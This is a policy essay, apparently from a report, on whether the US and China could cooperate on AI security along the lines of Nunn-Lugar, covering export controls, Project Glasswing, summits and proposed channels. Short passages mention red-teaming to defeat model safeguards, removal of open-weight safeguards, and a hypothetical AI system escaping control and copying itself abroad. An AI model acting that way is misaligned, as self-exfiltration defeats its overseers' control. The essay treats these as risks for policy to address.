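Sharing threat intelligence costs less and adds little to a rival's capability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. It serves American organisations, but some of the flaws will be in software that Chinese companies also use. Warning those companies would protect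 them from criminals but make American spying somewhat harder.

Outside testing is another possibility. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, American and British government testers and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. A Chinese developer might value similar tests, but the testers would learn its weaknesses. Testers from a third country might be easier to accept, although Beijing would hardly consider Britain neutral.

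Legal protection would matter most to the company giving the help. The umbrella agreement with Russia shielded American contractors from liability for accidents. An American AI company advising a Chinese one would also want written assurance from the US government that its advice was not an illegal export.

### Project Glasswing

The AI company Anthropic has already run a protective programme of its own. In April 2026 it judged its model Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The 11 launch partners were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also received access.

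Like Nunn-Lugar, Glasswing mostly provided help in kind. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new members.

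No Chinese institution took part. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A think tank doesn't run hospitals or power stations, so Anthropic might have answered a Chinese organisation that did run them differently. But Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing national security. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Chinese officials privately feared someone would turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon.

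Anthropic's opposition to helping Chinese AI developers goes beyond what the law requires. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its safeguards were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips. Sherwood News describes a 2026 paper in which the company argued at length for export controls. In 1994, Los Alamos wanted to work with Chinese weapons scientists, and officials in Washington held it back. With AI the positions could be reversed, and an American government that wanted a security exchange might have to persuade Anthropic first.

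Glasswing is also only a partial precedent, because it protects other people's software from a hazardous capability but does not protect model weights. China could benefit from it without being a member, since anyone there who uses public code can install the repairs made by the Linux Foundation's developers. Software that only Chinese organisations use is harder to protect. If Anthropic scanned it for them, an American company would learn of each flaw before its Chinese owner could fix it, and few Chinese officials would trust the company to keep that knowledge from American intelligence.

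### The unenforced rule on model weights

The main American attempt to control exports of model weights was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the rule created a new control category for weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and could have stored them there only under strict security conditions.

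The rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training but, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed models. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent proliferation.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. The rule was still legally in effect as of 12 May 2026, though people often describe it as rescinded. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that Commerce had not taken the formal steps needed to repeal it.

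Other controls still apply. Kharon reports that when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, it also warned that American chips or cloud services might need a licence if they were used to train or run models for companies headquartered in China. So an American company could break the law by giving a Chinese developer computing power in a well-guarded data centre, even if it had good reasons.

Handing over the weights would be legally risky even without the 2025 rule. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Access to weights probably counts as such a release, so an inspection in California that gave a Chinese engineer access to them could be an export to China.

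### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, Commerce went further and treated the use of a model as an export. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

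The government apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. In three earlier opinions, Commerce had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or code. The Harvard Law Review also doubts the government's case, because a user sees only a model's answers. The government could reply that answers are enough for distillation, but the article notes that export rules do not usually treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release.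 One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order.

Commerce then lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions could now use the model. Four days later Commerce withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while the company and the government discussed wider access.

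A security exchange that relied on an American model could end just as abruptly. President Bush's failure to certify Russia in 2002 stopped new Nunn-Lugar projects, but existing ones could continue. The order to Anthropic cut off foreign customers, including those in allied countries, the same day. Such interruptions give foreigners a reason to choose models that Washington cannot switch off. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might give a big boost to open models, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

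Ordinary security advice is probably safer under American law. Advice on staff vetting, for example, gives a Chinese company no weights, chips or access to a model. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which is another reason to publish security tools openly. But the Commerce Department can at any time send a company a confidential letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction, so a cautious lawyer would want official assurance before the first meeting.

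### Permission from Beijing

China has its own restrictions. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technology and technical data as well as goods. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data that bear on national security, a phrase with no clear limits. A Chinese engineer who described a data centre's defences to Americans without permission could face serious penalties.

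Permission would remove most of the difficulty, and in 1994 the director of China's weapons academy could give that permission himself. An American company would also need its government's approval for some kinds of help, but the government would have more trouble making an unwilling company take part.

### Military-grade security and the 2026 order

Some Americans want their government to take much more responsibility for AI laboratories. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that Chinese-made parts could give attackers a way in. The December 2026 security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic support Arnold's main point.

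Arnold would leave low-risk models almost alone. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information about them and test them for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy around weights and new training methods. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances and continuous security training. The government would treat these models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and would share the cost, which Arnold presents as an investment in the companies rather than a burden.

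Arnold says that secure data centres take years to build, while models advance in months. This is a reason to start early, but the first models to need such protection may still not get it. Requiring clearances could also exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes less secrecy and more supervision. Within six months, American standards bodies, nuclear laboratories and security agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

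The June 2026 executive order does much less than either proposal. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires protection against leaks while the government has this access, but it does not require companies to guard their own weights. It also states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise compulsory licensing.

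Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, think the voluntary scheme could become a basis for stronger federal oversight. In October the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) for strengthening the order so that the public would not have to take AI safety on faith. The scheme is hard to judge from outside. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), officials finished it in August but had not published it by September. China therefore could not check what American companies had agreed to, even if they all kept their word.

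The order will help cooperation with China mainly because American officials will know more about the most dangerous models before release. It does not let them promise that a company will guard its weights or admit a visitor. Arnold's plan would give them more power to make such promises, but it would also turn security methods into state secrets, and an American engineer who discussed them with a Chinese colleague could go to prison. A published hazard scale would avoid this problem, because Chinese developers could read it and adopt the same safeguards without permission from the U.S. government.

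## US–China talks on AI and the proposals that borrow from threat reduction

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and, according to Washington, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had publicly offered to help guard the other's model weights or chips. Scholars in both countries have suggested going further, and some of their ideas resemble parts of Nunn-Lugar, though they usually don't mention the program by name.

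### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from the risks of AI and how to address them to politics and trade. Different delegations might not have prevented this, because the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chinese engineers would also have had instructions to complain about the restrictions.

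That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not agree on a way to verify this, which would have required an inspector to see inside a nuclear command system. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons. Such promises are easy to make and keep but probably change little.

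In the same month, a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and develop good practice for testing advanced AI. It was one of the main official efforts to agree on how to test dangerous models, but China was not among the initial members.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced it was withholding Mythos from general release. President Trump met Xi in Beijing the following month. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His statement seems to be the closest any official from either side has come to the aim of Nunn-Lugar. China's foreign ministry was less specific, confirming on 19 May that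 the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

The two governments described the rest of the summit differently too. Liu, in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compares their statements and finds that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai was similarly restrained, describing a search for a "realistic and manageable pathway" to long-term dialogue.

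Over the summer each side gave the other reasons for suspicion. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials had argued that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official could reasonably read it as an admission that the talks were a way of gathering intelligence. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected Washington to keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI.

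On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing arrangement for trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Geneva conversation had strayed into trade, but this time AI was on the agenda of a trade meeting, with the Treasury secretary leading for the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical specialists, but it is unclear whether the governments did so.

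Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI, which both governments confirmed, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry welcomed the term, though Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "AI".

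The two sides left the channel largely undefined. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Even so, the agreement went further than some experts had expected. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested the dialogue could set up a way to manage crises, with red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation, misuse by third parties and model theft. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. By late September the governments had agreed on a crisis channel but had announced no red lines. News reports of the agreement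 do not mention model theft or Bessent's earlier aim of keeping models away from non-state actors.

### Shenzhen and the unfinished trade deal

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later, as the Chinese commentators had predicted, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

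Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, despite allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive, which China's foreign ministry called a smear. Bessent said the allegations did not come up. In 1999, accusations of espionage ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. The new dialogue may be harder to stop this way because the two presidents personally support it, or it may have put too few engineers in contact to attract the same suspicion.

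Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the scope of this rule is somewhat unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first referred to "any military decisions", then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks on AI, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no such rule. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, which sounds more like an aim than a finished agreement.

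It is also unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which the two governments extended by only two months from 10 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' fears that the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain the relationship.

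### What the proposals would involve

Nunn-Lugar combined assistance, funding and joint protection. Nearly all the AI proposals include only assistance, and most limit it to advice and information. The table compares the main ideas.

| Idea | Who would act | What it would reveal | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing tests and safety practices | Government specialists | Which dangers each side tests for, and how well | Run the other side's test on a public model |
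| Common limits on dangerous answers | Governments agree the limits and companies apply them | The list of forbidden subjects | Put forbidden requests to released models |
| Sharing information about attackers | Companies, police and security agencies | Customer data and methods of detection | Compare reports with one's own evidence |
| Incident alerts | Officials in both capitals | That something has gone wrong, and possibly why | Investigate independently |
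| Joint rules for open-weight models | Developers test before publishing | Abilities of unreleased models | Test the model after publication |
| Joint laboratory | Researchers from both countries | The shared models themselves | Work there, though each side could keep better models at home |

### Comparing tests and safety practices

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities, makes them behave as intended, and keeps them inside secure environments. Neither would make concessions in exchange for this information. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, because each country would act on its own judgement, whatever the other did. They also suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings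 if something urgent happened.

The arrangement needs no inspectors because nobody promises anything. That makes it easy to start, but a government that heard about a good security practice could not tell whether companies in the other country had adopted it, whereas in Russia the Americans could at least see the fences they had paid for.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the goals of the talks should include agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI, along with modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation before the two sides had enough trust for one. McGuire agrees with them that export controls should stay out of the talks. They disagree partly about whether trust or obligations should come first. The Russian programme began with written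 obligations, including the certifications that Congress demanded, but engineers built most of the trust by working together. An exchange of best practices on AI would include little joint engineering.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests more precisely where engineers might start. It examines whether joint research in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other, and suggests that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its chips, ideally without exposing anything else. It is probably the closest AI equivalent to the information barriers that American and Russian engineers designed for warheads. It would also be useful if the two countries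 later made promises that needed checking.

### Common limits on what models will do

Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have convened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In a set of essays by American and Chinese participants, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. His reason is "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the model with the weakest restrictions. If nine of ten equally capable models refuse to help with an attack, the attacker will use the tenth.

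This proposal is easier to check than most because anyone with access to a model can test it. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 1 per cent of forbidden requests. A tester who sends 300 independent requests has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In practice the requests would not be fully independent, and a skilled attacker would keep trying new wordings. But the test does not require visiting a company or its data centre.

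Such checks would be easier for American officials than for Chinese officials. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so American testers can download them, whereas Anthropic, for example, blocks Chinese-controlled companies from using its models. Beijing might therefore ask for a way to test American models before agreeing to common limits, but Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in the United States.

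Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards after its release, which no test at the time of release can prevent. How to prevent it is an unsolved technical problem, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries should work on it together. But they warn American officials not to use the talks to press China to stop publishing its models. China has chosen open models to get its technology adopted at home and abroad, so it would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. The Trump administration also supports open models and has said they have "geostrategic value".

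Because nobody can undo a release, general restrictions on publishing weights would do more to limit proliferation than most of the other proposals, but they would conflict with both governments' policies. The two governments might accept a narrower rule, under which each would require its own developers to test whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons before publishing it, and to withhold it if it could. Developers would not need to share their results with the rival government, which could test the published model itself. But the rival could detect a breach only after publication, too late to stop the model from spreading.

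### Sharing information about attackers

Chan's second proposal is that the two countries tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI models. They could share examples of requests and answers, patterns of behaviour and possibly the identities of those involved. A group might plan an attack with an American model and carry it out with a Chinese one, and neither company would see the whole pattern on its own.

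This could expose innocent customers and the methods that companies use to catch attackers. Existing cryptography offers a partial solution, which works somewhat like an information barrier. Suppose each company has a list of email addresses it has banned. It turns each address into a number, h, and disguises that number by raising it to a secret power, in a kind of arithmetic that makes the step very hard to reverse. The companies exchange the disguised numbers and each applies its own secret power to the other's list. Since

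(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

an address on both lists produces the same final number, whichever company's power came first. The companies can then find the addresses they have both banned without reading the rest of each other's lists.

They should compare only lists of banned accounts. If they compared complete customer lists, a government could add the addresses of dissidents and find out whether they used the service. The method would miss any attacker who opened a new account with a new address, which is easy to do. It is probably more useful for payment details or other information that is harder to change.

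The shared information would be most useful if police acted on it. Chan notes that the United States and China have cooperated to a limited degree on counterterrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation on drugs and online fraud had produced good results. But such cooperation requires both governments to agree that someone is a criminal, and American officials suspect that some of the hackers using AI tools work with the Chinese state. China is unlikely to hand over information about its own hackers, and the United States would not do so either.

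### Warning each other of incidents

The September agreement already includes a version of Chan's third proposal, an emergency channel. Chan gives the example of a criminal group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. The channel would let the accused government deny responsibility before the attacked country retaliated.

A denial alone would not be convincing, however, because a guilty government would send one too. It would need to include evidence, such as records showing who controlled the attacking computers, and that evidence might reveal how the sender monitors foreign networks. Officials would need to decide in advance what they could safely disclose. Without a deadline for reporting an incident, they might also be tempted to wait until they fully understood it, and by then the warning might be useless.

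The channel would work better when the sender needed help. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and copied itself to servers in the other country, only that country's authorities could quickly shut those servers down, so the sender would have a strong reason to admit the problem and describe the system accurately. The incentive is less clear when model weights are stolen, because warning the rival could help catch the thief but would also tell the rival's intelligence services that a valuable file was in circulation.

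### A joint laboratory

Another idea is a joint US–China laboratory, where the two countries would share models instead of guarding them from each other. Researchers would also gain experience working together, as they did in the Russian exchanges. But the laboratory would still have to keep dangerous models away from criminals, and more people in more places would have access to them.

It would also resemble the kind of research exchange with China's weapons laboratories that the US government refused to approve in the 1990s. A laboratory that worked only on safety methods and models anyone can download would be easier to accept. If it worked on the most capable models, neither side could confirm that the other had contributed its best work, and companies in both countries would have commercial reasons to withhold theirs.

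### The missing Nunn-Lugar plan for AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a Nunn-Lugar programme for AI. Such a plan would have to specify which sites one country would help secure in the other, who would pay, who would visit and how they would check the results. The existing proposals leave most of this out. Nor does anyone seem to have proposed in detail paying China to give up chips, or funding civilian jobs for AI researchers who might otherwise sell dangerous knowledge.

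If the United States bought chips from China, as it bought uranium from Russia's dismantled warheads, China could spend the money on replacements, since it is trying to make more chips of its own. Offering China better chips as a reward for security is no more promising. Bessent said in November that China was developing its own AI chips and ordering few of Nvidia's second-tier H200s, which it was allowed to buy. Chips of that class would not give the United States much leverage. Newer ones might, but few American officials would want to supply them.

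Frontier AI researchers are too well paid for job grants to matter. This could change after a crash in the industry, when a company might close and leave nobody responsible for its employees and model weights. That situation would most resemble Russia in 1992, and each government would presumably deal with it at home first.

### Chinese conditions and American doubts

In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, broadly agrees with Chan but sets three conditions for cooperation. Cooperation should address specific dangers instead of political values, begin with small, separate steps, and leave countries free to use AI for development. Qi suggests starting with similar safeguards in both countries to keep AI from helping with chemical and biological weapons, limited exchanges between regulators and research institutions, and Track II discussions of hypothetical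 crises.

The third condition could cause the most difficulty. Qi warns that rules designed mainly to restrict technology could hold back legitimate innovation and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He wants the United States and China to help other countries build the capacity to manage AI risks. Many American proposals aim mainly to stop capabilities from spreading. To a Chinese reader, a rule that keeps a model from terrorists may look much like one that keeps it from Chinese companies, especially while the United States is tightening chip controls.

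Qi also doubts that promises between governments are enough, because models, cloud services and skilled people cross borders through companies and research groups. Qi notes that governments, laboratories and companies already share early warnings of disease. A similar system for AI could include companies and depend less on relations between the US and Chinese presidents, although China's government would still control what its companies could report.

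Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at Brookings, supports Chan's ideas but asks whether they would be enough. He points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive facilities that make arms control easier, and that countries have never agreed on a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Detection is a serious problem when people run a downloaded model on a few computers, but less of a problem for the huge data centres used to train frontier models, which are hard to hide.

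More fundamentally, O'Hanlon also doubts that safeguards against misuse will work unless the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against each other. He therefore ends by urging China and Taiwan to reach, within most readers' lifetimes, a settlement both can accept. Supporters of technical cooperation could reply that it is most needed while there is no such settlement, and that American and Soviet officials discussed nuclear safety before the Cold War ended. But a crisis over Taiwan is the most likely way for a US–China programme to end.

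### What could survive a rupture

After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks and suspended cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal immigrants. These areas of cooperation were among those Xi praised in Shenzhen four years later. A common interest in catching criminals did not prevent the suspension, and an exchange of information about people who misuse AI would probably stop just as quickly.

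The official dialogue looks fragile too, because it is attached to the trade talks. A dispute over tariffs could end it even if neither side had a complaint about AI. Moving it to technical agencies might protect it better, though Russia's withdrawal from nuclear cooperation shows that technical work can also be a target for retaliation.

An alert channel could remain in place, since it costs little and both sides might want it most in a crisis. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The governments could make such refusals less likely by using the channel for routine tests and minor incidents, so that answering became an ordinary duty rather than a political concession.

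Track II talks are more durable than official ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019 and continued through the suspension of official contacts in 2022. Its participants can keep developing ideas until governments want them again, but they cannot order a company to change its security or tell another government what their own intelligence services know.

Measures that each country takes for its own reasons have the best chance of lasting. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, yet that November Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. Safeguards against biological misuse could also last if both governments wrote them into their own rules, and published methods for testing models could last too. If relations broke down, American officials might no longer hear from Chinese regulators, but they could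 still download and test the next Chinese open-weight model.
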